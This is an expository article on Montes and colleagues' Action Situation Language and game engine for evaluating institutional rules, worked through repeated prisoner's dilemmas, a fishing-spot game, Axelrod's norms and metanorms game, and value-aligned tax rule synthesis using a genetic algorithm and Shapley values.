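Here *z* runs over the end states, P(*z*) is the probability of reaching *z*, and f(*z*) is its score. With total payoff as the criterion, the formula gives the same expected welfare for the single-round dilemma with a fine as the earlier hand calculation.

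The players' payoffs and the criterion are separate inputs. A clinic could assume that each booking agent cares only about its own user and still score the outcomes by how long the sickest patient waits. Because the tree keeps chance events as separate branches instead of averaging over them, the criterion can also penalise rare disasters or large gaps between players.

An analyst can build the tree with one call to AI4Europe's open-source library *ngames*, passing it the three files, the priority threshold and the maximum number of rounds.

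### Three rule sets for a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Montes and colleagues first tried the method on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs, a player earns 6 for each round in which the other player cooperates, plus 3 for each round in which the player itself defects.

Under the default rules, both players always defect. Nobody ever earns the 6, and each ends with 3 × 3 = 9.

The next rule set bans a third defection in a row. Montes and colleagues write it as a choice rule that removes "defect" from a player's options after two consecutive defections, with control rules that keep count. Each player now defects in two of the three rounds, the most allowed, and cooperates in the other. Both end with 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. The players cooperate only as much as the ban forces them to, but each benefits from the other's one round of cooperation.

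The last rule set replaces the result of mutual defection with a lottery. If both players defect, a fair coin determines which of them gets 9 and which gets 0. Montes and colleagues have in mind two countries that both keep polluting until extreme weather damages one of them at random and the other gains sales at its expense. The language handles this rule like any other override, although it is unlikely to be proposed as a regulation. Defecting against a defector now earns 4.5 on average, still more than the 0 from cooperating, so both players defect throughout. After two rounds, the totals are 18 and 0 with probability 1/4, 9 and 9 with probability 1/2, and 0 and 18 with probability 1/4.

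Readers should not compare these totals directly, because Montes and colleagues stopped the lottery game after two rounds to keep the picture of the tree readable. The average payoff of 9 looks identical to the default result, but the default players needed three rounds to earn it and would have had only 6 after two. The cap would have had no effect over two rounds, since it first applies in the third. For a fair comparison, the lottery has to run for three rounds as well:

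| Rule set, three rounds | Final payoffs | Expected total | Expected payoff of the worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9 and 9 | 18 | 9 |
| At most two defections in a row | 12 and 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Lottery after mutual defection | 18 and 9 (probability 3/4), or 27 and 0 (1/4) | 27 | 6.75 |

Of the three, the lottery has the highest total welfare but the lowest payoff for the worse-off player. The two players never both receive its average of 13.5, because their payoffs always differ by at least 9. A community that looked only at the average would choose the lottery, even though it leaves a player with nothing in one case out of four.

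### Several equilibria, one answer

The capped game has many equilibria because a player's total is the same whichever round it chooses for its one round of cooperation. Both players could cooperate in the first round and then defect twice, or defect twice and then cooperate because they must. In the published solution, each player tosses a coin in the first round to decide whether to cooperate. This leads to nine possible end states, and each player receives 12 in all of them.

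This is harmless if the criterion is total payoff, but it matters if the community cares how the players reach that total. The probability that both cooperate in the first round is 1/4 in the published solution, but 1 in some equally valid equilibria and 0 in others.

In other games, the equilibria also differ in their payoffs. In the earlier variant of the single-round dilemma, mutual defection pays each player 5 and the expected fine is 4. Without the fine, both players defect and total welfare is 10. With it, both may cooperate, for a total of 12, or both may defect and risk the fines, for an expected total of 2. In a third equilibrium, each cooperates with probability 1/2, for an expected total of 6. The fine can therefore raise welfare slightly or lower it substantially, and an analyst who sees only one equilibrium will miss the other possible outcomes.

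The code of Montes and colleagues reports only one equilibrium, even when a game has several. It searches for strategies that minimise the players' combined incentive to deviate. This incentive is zero at every equilibrium, so the search does not favour a good equilibrium over a bad one. Backward induction can then spread the effect of this arbitrary choice, because the equilibrium selected in a late round determines the payoffs that players expect in earlier rounds.

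For small games, the analyst could instead compute every equilibrium of each round and report the best and worst scores. If a rule set beats its rival even in its worst equilibrium, the choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the recommendation. Otherwise, the analyst needs evidence about which equilibrium the agents would reach, such as how they behave now.

### How fast the tree grows

If each of *n* agents has *a* actions in each of *T* rounds, and there are no chance events, the tree has *a* to the power *nT* complete paths. Two agents with two actions and three rounds give 2⁶ = 64 paths. Ten agents give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Chance events multiply the number further.

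The formal result of Montes and colleagues agrees with this count. In the worst case, the time to build the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents, rounds and control rules. They suggest spreading the work over many processors, since the engine can build all the rounds at one depth independently. Building every branch of the last round at once would take 16 processors for the two-player dilemma and more than a million with ten agents.

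Some of the tree's growth is avoidable. The 64 paths of the default game end in only 16 different pairs of totals, because the order in which players defect doesn't change what they earn. The engine gives each path its own branch, whereas the maps of states used in model checking would merge paths that differ only in this order. Merging them would help most on a platform with many interchangeable agents. The method currently suits a handful of agents and a few decisions. The worked examples in the 2022 paper have two or three players.

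### What the language leaves out

Montes and colleagues proved that the language can describe every extensive-form game that consists of rounds of simultaneous moves, and no others. Players in these games do not see each other's current moves, but they know everything that happened in earlier rounds. A prediction market host therefore cannot use the language to test a rule that delays the release of traders' positions, because such a rule works entirely by hiding past moves. Montes and colleagues left out information rules because they expected these rules to make the games much more complex.

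The engine also applies boundary and position rules only once, before play begins, so agents cannot join, leave or change roles afterwards. An analyst can approximate a suspension with a choice rule that removes all of an offender's actions for a time. To model a platform where new agents arrive every hour, the analyst would have to list all of them in advance, and each one would make the tree larger.

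The model does not yet include how a community chooses its rules. Montes and colleagues suggest describing a vote or a negotiation as a separate action situation whose outcome would add rules to another one, but they have not built this connection. At present, someone outside the model reads the scores and edits the file. The model therefore cannot predict whether the agents would adopt the rule set with the best score, or whether some would block it because they profit from the current one.

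They also propose automatic checks of the descriptions themselves, which could catch contradictory rules or a role that has no actions.

### Other ways to write rules and build models

Researchers had written games in a form that computers can read long before 2021. The Game Description Language is used in general game playing, a field that builds programs that can play any game from its written rules. Like the Action Situation Language, it has statements for the starting position, the legal moves, their effects and the end of the game. But it doesn't separate what a community can change from what it cannot. It also has no priorities, so an added regulation can't override the default, and an analyst would have to edit the original description for every proposal. Each description must also state every fact that stays the same after a move, whereas the Action Situation Language's engine carries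 those facts over automatically.

Unlike the Action Situation Language, GDL-II, an extension of the older language, allows players to have incomplete knowledge of past moves. GDL-II restricts chance events to equally likely results, though an analyst could still express a one-in-four chance of detection by making detection one of four equally likely results.

The Institutional Grammar is much closer to how people write rules. Sue Crawford and Ostrom designed it to break a written or spoken rule into five parts. Applied to a version of the booking cap with a penalty, they would be:

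| Part | In the booking rule |
|---|---|
| Attributes: whom it applies to | Agents that book for patients |
| Deontic: must, must not or may | must not |
| Aim: the action or outcome | request another slot |
| Conditions: when it applies | while they hold two bookings, |
| Or else: the consequence of a breach | or else they lose their deposit. |

A statement that lacks both the "must not" and the "or else" describes a strategy. The grammar helps turn documents into rules. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025), for example, uses it to extract roles, actions and deontics from the governance texts of software projects. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) explains how to classify whole statements by Ostrom's types of rule, which would help an analyst decide whether a sentence belongs in a boundary rule or a choice rule.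 Montes and colleagues borrowed Ostrom's classification but not the grammar's five-part form, because its designers did not intend it for machines.

MAIA, short for Modelling Agent systems based on Institutional Analysis, does use the five-part form. Amineh Ghorbani and colleagues published it in 2013, also to make Ostrom's framework executable. The user enters a description in a web application, which generates a program for an agent-based simulation. In the simulation, software agents act step by step while the analyst watches. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through institutions, cites MAIA as proof that Ostrom's concepts translate into working simulations.

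Montes and colleagues see the behaviour model as the main difference between MAIA and their own engine. A MAIA user must specify how the agents decide before the simulation can run, and must tailor this to each setting. Their engine builds the tree first, and the analyst can then apply the same equilibrium calculation to any tree. This makes settings easier to compare, but it doesn't make the assumption of equilibrium play more accurate. Simulation is more practical for large groups because each run follows a single path. Adding an agent adds roughly one decision per step to a run, but it multiplies the number of paths in the tree. However, simulation shows the analyst only a sample of what could happen.

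*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) combines simulation with equilibrium analysis to study Ostrom's action situations, with some help from language models. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the researcher picks a few strategies, simulates their combinations, and looks for equilibria in a table of the average payoffs. This avoids building the full game tree, but the result covers only the strategies the researcher picked.

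Language models may also make it unnecessary to learn a special notation. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) used language models to turn plain-English descriptions of games into trees for Gambit, a standard program for computing equilibria. Showing a model only examples worked poorly, especially when players lacked information about earlier moves. They therefore had the model first work out what each player knows, then write code for the whole tree and correct it when it failed to run. This was considerably more accurate than the simpler methods they tested.

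Their system can represent the hidden moves that the Action Situation Language cannot. But it turns the text directly into a tree, without a separate list of rules. To test a new fine, the analyst has to describe the game again and trust the model to change nothing else. If a language model wrote the three files instead, the rules would stay separate and a person could check each one, though the model could still misread a rule.

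### Scoring rules by values

The only published applications of the language appear to be by Montes and colleagues. The most developed, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023), uses it to let an agent judge rule sets by values such as equality or conformity. For each value, a function scores every end state from −1, if the state strongly opposes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The rule set's alignment with the value is the expected score, by the same formula as before. Montes notes that a designer may prefer to weight very bad outcomes by more than their probability.

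An agent can also compute the alignment from what it believes to be another agent's point of view. It may believe that the other agent defines equality differently, or has different information about who earned what. These estimates are meant for negotiation, where an agent that can estimate how others would score a rule can propose one they might accept.

However, changing the point of view changes only the scoring. The agent still predicts behaviour using its own assumptions about payoffs and equilibrium. Suppose two booking agents both value equal access, but only one expects users to evade the cap by opening second accounts. They would disagree about the cap because they predict different behaviour, and the calculation would not capture that difference.

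Montes compared candidate rule sets by testing each in turn, and left automatic search over rules written in the language to future work.

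## Rules for a fishery and for punishing cheats

Some fishing spots yield far more than others, and fishers who want the same spot may fight over it. In *The nature of common pool resource problems*, Gardner, Ostrom and Walker point out that such conflict adds to the cost of catching fish. They modelled the choice of spot as a game to see how different rules affect the damage from fighting and the cost of travel. *Rules, games, and common-pool resources*, by Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, contains the version that Montes and colleagues later ran through their game engine.

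### Two fishers and no rule

Two fishers start on the shore and each choose a spot at the same moment. Spot 1 is worth 10 to whoever gets it and spot 2 is worth 5. If they choose different spots, the game ends. If they choose the same spot, each decides whether to stay or leave for the other one. Leaving lowers a fisher's payoff by 2. If both stay or both leave, they meet again and fight. The winner gets the spot and the loser gets −6.

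Suppose that the fishers are equally strong, so each wins half of all fights. Backward induction starts with the second decision. If both are at spot 1 and both stay, each expects ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2. A fisher who leaves while the other stays gets 5 − 2 = 3. If both leave, they fight over spot 2 after paying for the trip, and each expects ½ × 5 + ½ × (−6) − 2 = −2.5. One fisher's payoffs are therefore:

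| At spot 1 | The other stays | The other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 10 |
| Leave | 3 | −2.5 |

Each fisher wants to do the opposite of the other. The game has two equilibria in which one stays and the other leaves, and a third in which both choose at random. In the third, each stays just often enough that the other expects the same payoff from staying as from leaving. If *x* is the probability of staying, then 2*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 3*x* − 2.5(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 25/27, or about 93 per cent. Each fisher's expected payoff is then about 2.6. The same calculation at spot 2 gives a 37 per cent chance of staying and an expected payoff of about 3.0.

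These values feed into the first decision:

| Leaving the shore | The other goes to spot 1 | The other goes to spot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to spot 1 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Go to spot 2 | 5 | 3.0 |

Again, each fisher wants to do the opposite of the other. If both randomise, each goes to spot 1 with probability 38/51, or about 75 per cent. They meet at spot 1 about 56 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of those meetings end in a fight. They meet at spot 2 about 6 per cent of the time, and about half of those meetings end in a fight. The total chance of a fight is 51 per cent. Each fisher expects about 4.5, which is less than the poorer spot would yield if uncontested.

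But there are also peaceful equilibria. If Alice always goes to spot 1 and Bob to spot 2, neither gains by switching, and together they earn the full 15. Equal fishers have no obvious way to decide who gets which spot, though, and a rule can provide one.

### The published forecast of violence

Montes and colleagues report that without a rule, violence occurs on over half of the paths of play. Their probabilities for the violent end states add up to 51 per cent, which matches the calculation for equal fishers only by coincidence. Their fishers are not equal, because the printed figures imply that Alice wins about 63 per cent of fights.

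That difference changes the equilibrium. In the published solution, Bob always stays when the two meet at spot 1, and Alice stays 82 per cent of the time. But if Bob always stays, Alice's expected payoff is 0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 6, or about 4.1, from staying and 3 from leaving. Alice would do better by always staying, so the published strategies are not an equilibrium.

In the exact equilibrium, Alice stays whatever Bob does. Bob expects slightly less than 0 from a fight and 3 from leaving, so he would leave. Anticipating this, he goes straight to spot 2 and gets 5, and nobody fights. A numerical search for an equilibrium can stop at a point that isn't one, and that may have happened here. The forecast of frequent violence is sound for equal fishers who randomise, but not for the two fishers in the published example. An analyst can catch an error like this by checking, at every position, whether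 any player would gain by switching actions.

### First to arrive and first to announce

Under the first rule that Montes and colleagues test, whoever reaches a spot first keeps it and the slower fisher has to leave. If two equally fast fishers race to spot 1, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 5 − 2 = 3, so each gets 6.5 on average. A fisher who goes to spot 2 instead gets 5. If the other fisher goes to spot 2, spot 1 is worth 10, while a race for spot 2 is worth 6.5 on average. Spot 1 is therefore better either way, so both fishers race for it. Nobody fights, but the loser always makes a wasted trip, which lowers the joint payoff from 15 to 13.

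The published figures agree with this result. Bob is the faster fisher in the example and wins 62 per cent of races, but Alice expects about 5.7 from racing and prefers it to a guaranteed 5. She would give up the race only if her chance of winning were below 2 in 7.

The second rule adds an announcer, whom the community picks at random. The announcer names a spot before anyone leaves the shore and is sure to win the race there. If the announcer goes somewhere else, the ordinary race applies.

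Suppose the announcer names spot 1 and goes there. The other fisher would get 3 by following and 5 by going to spot 2, so goes to spot 2. The announcer gets 10, the highest payoff in the game. If the announcer falsely names spot 2, both fishers still prefer spot 1 and race for it, with an expected payoff of 6.5 each. The announcer therefore does better by telling the truth, which also prevents the wasted trip. The engine predicts the same outcome with certainty.

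| Rule set, equal fishers | Predicted behaviour | Chance of a fight | Average payoff per fisher | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, both randomise | Often meet at spot 1 | 51% | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| No rule, peaceful equilibrium | Go to different spots | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| First to arrive | Race to spot 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 13 |
| First to announce | Go to different spots | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |

Both rules end the violence, but only the announcement rule also ends the race for the better spot. If the fishers already go to different spots by custom, the arrival rule could even do harm by giving them a reason to race, lowering their joint payoff by 2. The announcement rule cannot lower the joint payoff, because it yields 15, the most the fishery can produce. But it gives one fisher 10 and the other 5, and their payoffs even out only over many draws.

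There are no fights under the two rules partly because Montes and colleagues write both as regimented rules, which give a fisher who loses a race no option to stay and fight. With equal fishers, this makes no difference. If the winner stays, the loser gets 2 by fighting and 3 by leaving, so the loser would leave anyway. But a loser who wins more than 9 in 16 fights would rather stay, and Alice is such a fisher. If Bob won the race and Alice were free to stay, she would stay and Bob would back down, so the race would not decide who stayed. A community that wants to adopt the arrival rule therefore needs to know whether its slowest members are also its strongest.

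### Lotteries in real fisheries

Picking an announcer at random resembles the lotteries some fishing communities use to allocate sites. In *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, Kaivanto (2018) examines annual lotteries in Newfoundland, on the French Mediterranean coast, at Alanya in Turkey, and in South India and Sri Lanka, and argues that they implement a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a public random signal assigns each player an action, and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. Unlike independent randomising, a shared signal can prevent two fishers from choosing the same spot.

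Whether a lottery for fishing sites enforces itself depends on how much the sites' yields differ. In Kaivanto's version of the game, two fishers at the same site divide the catch equally instead of fighting. If one site yields 14 and the other 6, a fisher who drew the poor site gets 7 by intruding on the good one, so the lottery alone fails. If the good site yields only 10, intruding brings 5, and the fisher does better by staying at the poor site.

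Communities with fishing sites that vary greatly in quality have added other rules. At Alanya, the lottery only determines where each boat starts in a season-long rotation, so everyone gets a turn at the best sites. An intruder who refuses to move on wrongs a different neighbour every day. Monitoring takes almost no effort, because the rightful user of a site notices an intruder immediately.

### A monitor for the monitor

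The other example that Montes and colleagues run through the engine has no such built-in protection. It comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who asked in 1986 how a group can sustain a norm when punishing offenders also hurts the punisher. Axelrod calls a custom a norm if people usually follow it and often punish those they see breaking it.

In the engine's version of the norms game, agent *i* can cheat, which gives *i* 3 and takes 1 from each of the other two agents. A monitor *j* notices with probability 0.6 and can then punish *i*, which takes 9 from *i* and a further 2 from *j*.

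Backward induction starts with the monitor, *j*. After noticing cheating, *j* gets −3 if it punishes and −1 if it does nothing, so it does nothing. Agent *i* foresees this and cheats, because cheating brings it 3 and behaving brings it 0. If *j* were certain to punish the cheating it noticed, cheating would bring *i* only 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−6) = −2.4, so the penalty is large enough to deter *i*, but *j*'s threat to impose it is not credible.

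The metanorms game adds a second monitor, *k*, who notices *j*'s neglect with probability 0.6 and can punish it, with the same losses to punisher and punished. If *k* always punished the neglect it noticed, doing nothing would leave *j* with an expected payoff of −1 − 0.6 × 9 = −6.4. *j* would then prefer to punish *i* and accept −3, and *i* would stop cheating. But *k* also ends with −3 by punishing and −1 by doing nothing, so *k* does nothing, *j* does nothing and *i* cheats, as before. A third monitor to watch *k* would not help, because nobody can punish the last monitor in a chain, however long it is.

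In this model, a small reward works better than another monitor. If *j* receives anything above 2 for punishing a cheat, *j* will punish, *i* won't cheat, and nobody will have to pay the reward. This holds because *j* notices cheating by chance, without making an effort to watch.

In the small version, with only three agents, cheating raises total welfare by 1, since *i* gains 3 and the others lose 2 between them. An analyst who scored outcomes by total welfare would conclude there was nothing to fix. Axelrod's group had 20 members, so when one cheated, the others lost 19 between them and the total fell by 16.

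### Axelrod's simulations and the re-runs

Axelrod simulated 20 agents that followed fixed strategies instead of reasoning ahead. Each agent had a boldness, which determined how high a risk of being seen it would accept, and a vengefulness, the probability that it punished a cheat it had seen. After every four rounds, agents with scores well above average left two copies, those with scores well below average left none, and the rest left one. Small random mutations continually introduced new strategies.

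When agents could punish only cheats, Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three quite different ways, and he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. When agents could also punish those who failed to punish cheats, the norm took hold in all five runs. The engine forecasts the opposite pattern.

The two games also differ in size and repetition, but those differences do not explain the reversal. Selfish agents who reason backwards would let the norm collapse in Axelrod's game too. The last agent able to punish another for failing to punish would lose 2 points by doing so and gain nothing, so it would not do it. Agents would then have no reason to punish cheats, and cheating would go unchecked, as it does with three agents.

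Axelrod's simulation and backward induction model behaviour differently in two ways. In the simulation, the same vengefulness applies to cheats and to negligent monitors, so an agent cannot punish cheats and excuse the monitors. Backward induction treats these as separate decisions. The simulation also selects strategies by their relative scores. A punisher loses 2 and the offender loses 9, so the punisher gains on the offender but falls behind agents who only watched. If vengeful neighbours then punish those bystanders, punishing can be the more successful strategy.

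In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's program and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which nobody could have done in 1986. After 100 generations, the norm was in place in almost every run of the metanorms game, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The reason is that the norm undermines its own enforcement. Once agents have become timid, they cheat only when they are very unlikely to be seen. An agent that sees a cheat and lets it pass is then just as unlikely to be caught, so forgiving agents do slightly better than vengeful ones. When no one cheats, vengefulness doesn't affect scores and can drift down by chance. When bold agents reappear, too few others are willing to punish them.

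Galan and Izquierdo also varied the assumptions:

- With a tenth of the original mutation rate, the norm collapsed much sooner.
- When they divided both the penalty for neglect and the cost of imposing it by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. They considered these payoffs more realistic, since an agent in Axelrod's version could gain at most 3 per round by cheating but lose up to 3,078 in penalties for neglect.
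- When they raised the gain from cheating from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. More temptation meant more cheating to react to, so neglect was easier to detect.
- When they chose parents by pairing agents at random and copying the higher scorer, the norm collapsed early and almost always.

The result for temptation would surprise anyone who thinks of deterrence as weighing gains against expected penalties. Axelrod's article also did not specify some steps of the program, such as how to keep the population at exactly 20. Galan and Izquierdo warn that how the program handles generations in which every agent has the same score can significantly change the long-run result.

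Later work has not settled whether the two kinds of punishment have to be linked. A 2009 replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod, but not the speculation that they do. Galan and Izquierdo, by contrast, thought the norm unlikely to last without that link, because agents that obeyed but left the punishing to others would do better. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* re-examines when norms emerge and collapse, this time in computer systems without a central authority.

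### Relying on one behaviour model

A community that used only the engine would reject the second monitor as useless, while one that used only Axelrod's original runs would adopt it with confidence. Neither would learn that the result depended on the choice of behaviour model, and running the same model more often would not reveal this. Galan and Izquierdo needed longer runs to correct Axelrod's conclusion, but they also had to change the payoffs and the selection method to find out how easily it could be reversed.

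An analyst can instead compare the rule sets under several behaviour models and see whether the ranking changes. In the norms game, the value of the second monitor depends entirely on the behaviour model, so the community should find out how its members behave before adding one. Readers of a forecast also need to know what it assumes. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* describes ODD+D, a standard format for documenting simulations, which includes an account of how the simulated people make decisions.

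The right model for software agents may depend on how the population changes. Backward induction suits agents that calculate the best action for their own user and expect others to do the same. If users regularly switch to whichever agent has earned the most, successful strategies spread by copying, and a model like Axelrod's may be more accurate. Both processes could occur on one platform at different speeds.

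### Evidence on costly punishment

People do not behave quite like the agents in either model. *Appropriating the Commons* (2002) discusses laboratory experiments by Ostrom, Gardner and Walker in which participants drew money from a common pool. When participants could neither talk nor punish, the group took too much, much as the Nash equilibrium for selfish players predicts. The experimenters then let participants talk, or pay to fine each other. Many paid for fines that brought them nothing, which selfish players would never do.

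One explanation is that people like to punish wrongdoers, and Galan and Izquierdo cite supporting brain research. In the engine's norms game, a monitor would punish cheats if the satisfaction were worth more than 2, and the cheating would stop. It is less clear that people also like to punish those who neglect to punish. Galan and Izquierdo quote the observation that someone might grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at the others for failing to complain.

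In the field, fishers have also found ways to punish cheats at very little loss to themselves. Anthony Davis studied 33 fishers in Nova Scotia in the 1970s who had agreed where each kind of gear could go. They stopped sharing bait and the location of cod with anyone who broke the rules. A fisher who withholds bait gives up future favours from the offender but loses far less than Axelrod's 2 for every 9 inflicted, so fishers may feel little of the reluctance to punish that drives the engine's forecast.

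Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond markets and states*, describes the people in such settings as having complex motives. That is a reason to doubt a forecast that assumes villagers are selfish, but it doesn't show how software agents would act. A platform's host could measure this by letting agents give up some of their own payoff to punish others. With the payoffs above, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the first monitor punishes more than 5 in 9 of the cheats it notices. A selfish first monitor will do its job only if the second punishes more than 10 in 27 of the cases of neglect it notices.

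## Tax rules searched for equality and fairness

In the fishery and the norms game, the analyst compares a few prewritten rule sets. But many rules contain numbers, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine, and nobody can test every combination by hand. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses an algorithm to search for the numbers with the best predicted outcome.

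### Turning a value into a score

Montes and Sierra define a value as a broad principle, such as equality. To use a value as an evaluation criterion, the designer must define it for the particular setting. Equality might mean a narrow spread of wealth in a tax system and an even split of the chores in a household. The designer writes this definition as a function that scores every possible state of the society from −1 to 1, the scale Montes later used with game trees. Alignment, written Algn below, is again the expected score of the final state.

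A game tree for hundreds of agents would be far too large, so Montes and Sierra run 500 ten-round simulations of the society under each rule set and average the scores. They score only the final state, so a rule set can score well even if it leaves agents destitute in the early rounds. A designer who cares about the early rounds can score every round and take the average or the minimum.

### Two hundred taxpayers

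The example society has 200 agents, whose starting wealth is random and evenly spread between 0 and 100. In each round, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four rules then apply, with 12 numbers between them:

| Rule | What it sets | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The share of its wealth that an agent in each group pays into a common fund | 0 to 100% for each group |
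| Redistribution | The share of the fund that each group receives and splits equally among its members | 0 to 100% for each group, adding up to 100% |
| Detection | The chance of catching a tax evader in a given round | 0 to 50% |
| Fine | The extra share of its wealth that a caught evader pays on top of the tax | 0 to 100% |

The fund grows by 5 per cent before the agents get it back. Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to skip the tax in every round but still receive their share of the fund. The other 190 always pay. All the agents therefore act purely from habit and never change their behaviour in response to the rules.

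Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has everything. The equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini. In their example, fairness means that evaders should suffer for evading, so the fairness score is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group. To score both values together, they multiply the two scores and make the result negative if both are negative.

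Before any rule applies, the Gini index is about 1/3, which gives an equality score of about 0.33. About a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth by chance, so fairness starts at about −0.6.

### How the search works

Eleven of the 12 numbers can vary freely, since the fifth redistribution share follows from the other four. Even with only ten settings for each, there would be 100 billion rule sets. Montes and Sierra therefore use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best:

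1. Create 100 rule sets with random numbers inside the allowed ranges.
2. Simulate each one 500 times and compute its alignment.
3. Draw two rule sets at random and keep the better one as a parent. Do the same again to find a second parent.
4. Combine the parents. Each number in the child lies between the parents' numbers or slightly beyond them, with an adjustment so that the redistribution shares still add up to 100 per cent.
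5. Once there are enough children to replace the old population, swap the five worst children for the five best members of the old population.
6. Return to step 2. Stop when a rule set scores above 0.9, when 50 generations have passed without improvement, or after 500 generations.

One generation takes 50,000 simulated runs. The algorithm needs only the scores, whereas faster methods that follow the slope of a function would need a formula for how alignment changes with each tax rate. The drawback is that nobody knows how close the result is to the best possible one. A search that stops at the first score above 0.9 has found a good rule set but may have missed a better one.

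The search also takes place before the society starts. Montes and Sierra (2021) point out in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, an earlier version of the work, that this suits a designer who knows in advance which agents will take part. If agents come and go, someone may have to keep adjusting the rules while the system runs.

### The taxes it found

The search produced these rule sets for equality, for fairness and for both together:

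| | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Tax rates, poorest group to richest (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest group to richest (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
| Chance of detection (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 |
| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 |

The equality rules are close to a flat tax of 27 per cent with equal shares for all. Rich agents pay more than poor ones and get roughly the same back, so the gaps shrink. A person could have written that rule without a search. If everyone paid the flat tax and received an equal share, the Gini index would fall by about 28 per cent each round and end just above 0.01, for an alignment above 0.97. The society in the example does slightly worse because ten of its members don't pay.

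The fairness rules catch evaders about as often as the equality rules and fine them about as heavily. Montes and Sierra suggest that they achieve fairness through the taxes instead. Evaders who escape detection rise into the richest groups, which pay about 70 per cent of their wealth, while those who are caught fall towards the bottom. This leaves mostly law-abiding agents in the middle group, which receives the largest share of the fund. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who lands there has little chance of climbing out.

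The rules for both values together keep this trap at the bottom but have the highest fine of the three sets. Only evaders pay the fine, so it reduces equality less than taxing whole groups does.

### Which rule deserves the credit

To find out how much each rule contributes, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Imagine introducing the rules one at a time, and note how much the alignment rises when a given rule arrives. The rise depends on which rules are already there, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

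φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [Algn(earlier rules plus i) − Algn(earlier rules)]

Here *n* is the number of rules, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders. Suppose detection alone raises alignment by 0.2, a fine alone does nothing because nobody gets caught, and the two together raise it by 0.6. Detection adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The fine adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the joint gain of 0.6.

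The four tax rules can be ordered in 24 ways. A "missing" rule is given a neutral setting: no tax, no detection, no fine, or equal shares of the fund for every group. When all four rules are missing, nobody's wealth changes.

| Rule | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

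The values in each column should add up to the gain over the starting score. The equality values add up to 0.61, which is the final score of 0.95 minus the starting score of 0.34. The fairness values add up to 1.52, which is the difference between the final 0.93 and the starting −0.59. The values in the last column add up to 0.83, but Montes and Sierra give the total as 0.88 elsewhere in the paper, so at least one of the printed figures is wrong.

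The measured effect of a rule depends on what the analyst replaces it with. In the equality column, the neutral setting for redistribution already shares the fund equally, so the 0.03 shows only that the search's carefully tuned shares are hardly better than an equal split. Montes and Sierra infer that wealth evens out as soon as the taxes are collected, but a tax that takes nearly the same proportion from everyone barely changes the Gini index, and the gaps close later, when the fund is shared out.

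The column helps show which numbers matter. The fine contributes 0.01 to equality, so almost any fine would have worked about as well, and a community should not treat the 61 per cent as a recommendation.

A value of zero means that a rule has no effect on alignment if adding a rule never lowers the alignment, whichever other rules are present. Montes and Sierra found that this condition holds for the equality rules. It doesn't hold for the rules for fairness or for both values, where a rule can help in some combinations and do harm in others, and the effects can cancel out. The 0.00 in the table is therefore not a good reason to drop the taxes from the combined rule set.

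### Rules that serve two values

A rule set chosen for one value may neglect another. Montes and Sierra call a group of values compatible to degree *d* under a rule set if its alignment with every one of them is at least *d*. The degree of compatibility is therefore the lowest of the scores. They also ran the search again with this lowest score as the target, which produced a fourth rule set:

| Rule set found by searching for | Equality | Fairness | Product of both |
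|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Highest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Product of both | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

The equality rules do badly on fairness, but the fairness rules do reasonably well on equality. This is partly because the fairness rules push many law-abiding agents into the lower half of the wealth range along with the evaders, which narrows the distribution.

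The rule set with the highest compatibility isn't obviously the best compromise. It scores 0.03 higher on equality than the rules optimised for the product, but 0.14 lower on fairness. It also has the highest fine of the four rule sets, at 85 per cent, and splits the society into two clusters, one above and one below a wealth of 50, with all the evaders in the lower one. A designer who maximises only the minimum score will get this rule set even if most people would prefer the one optimised for the product.

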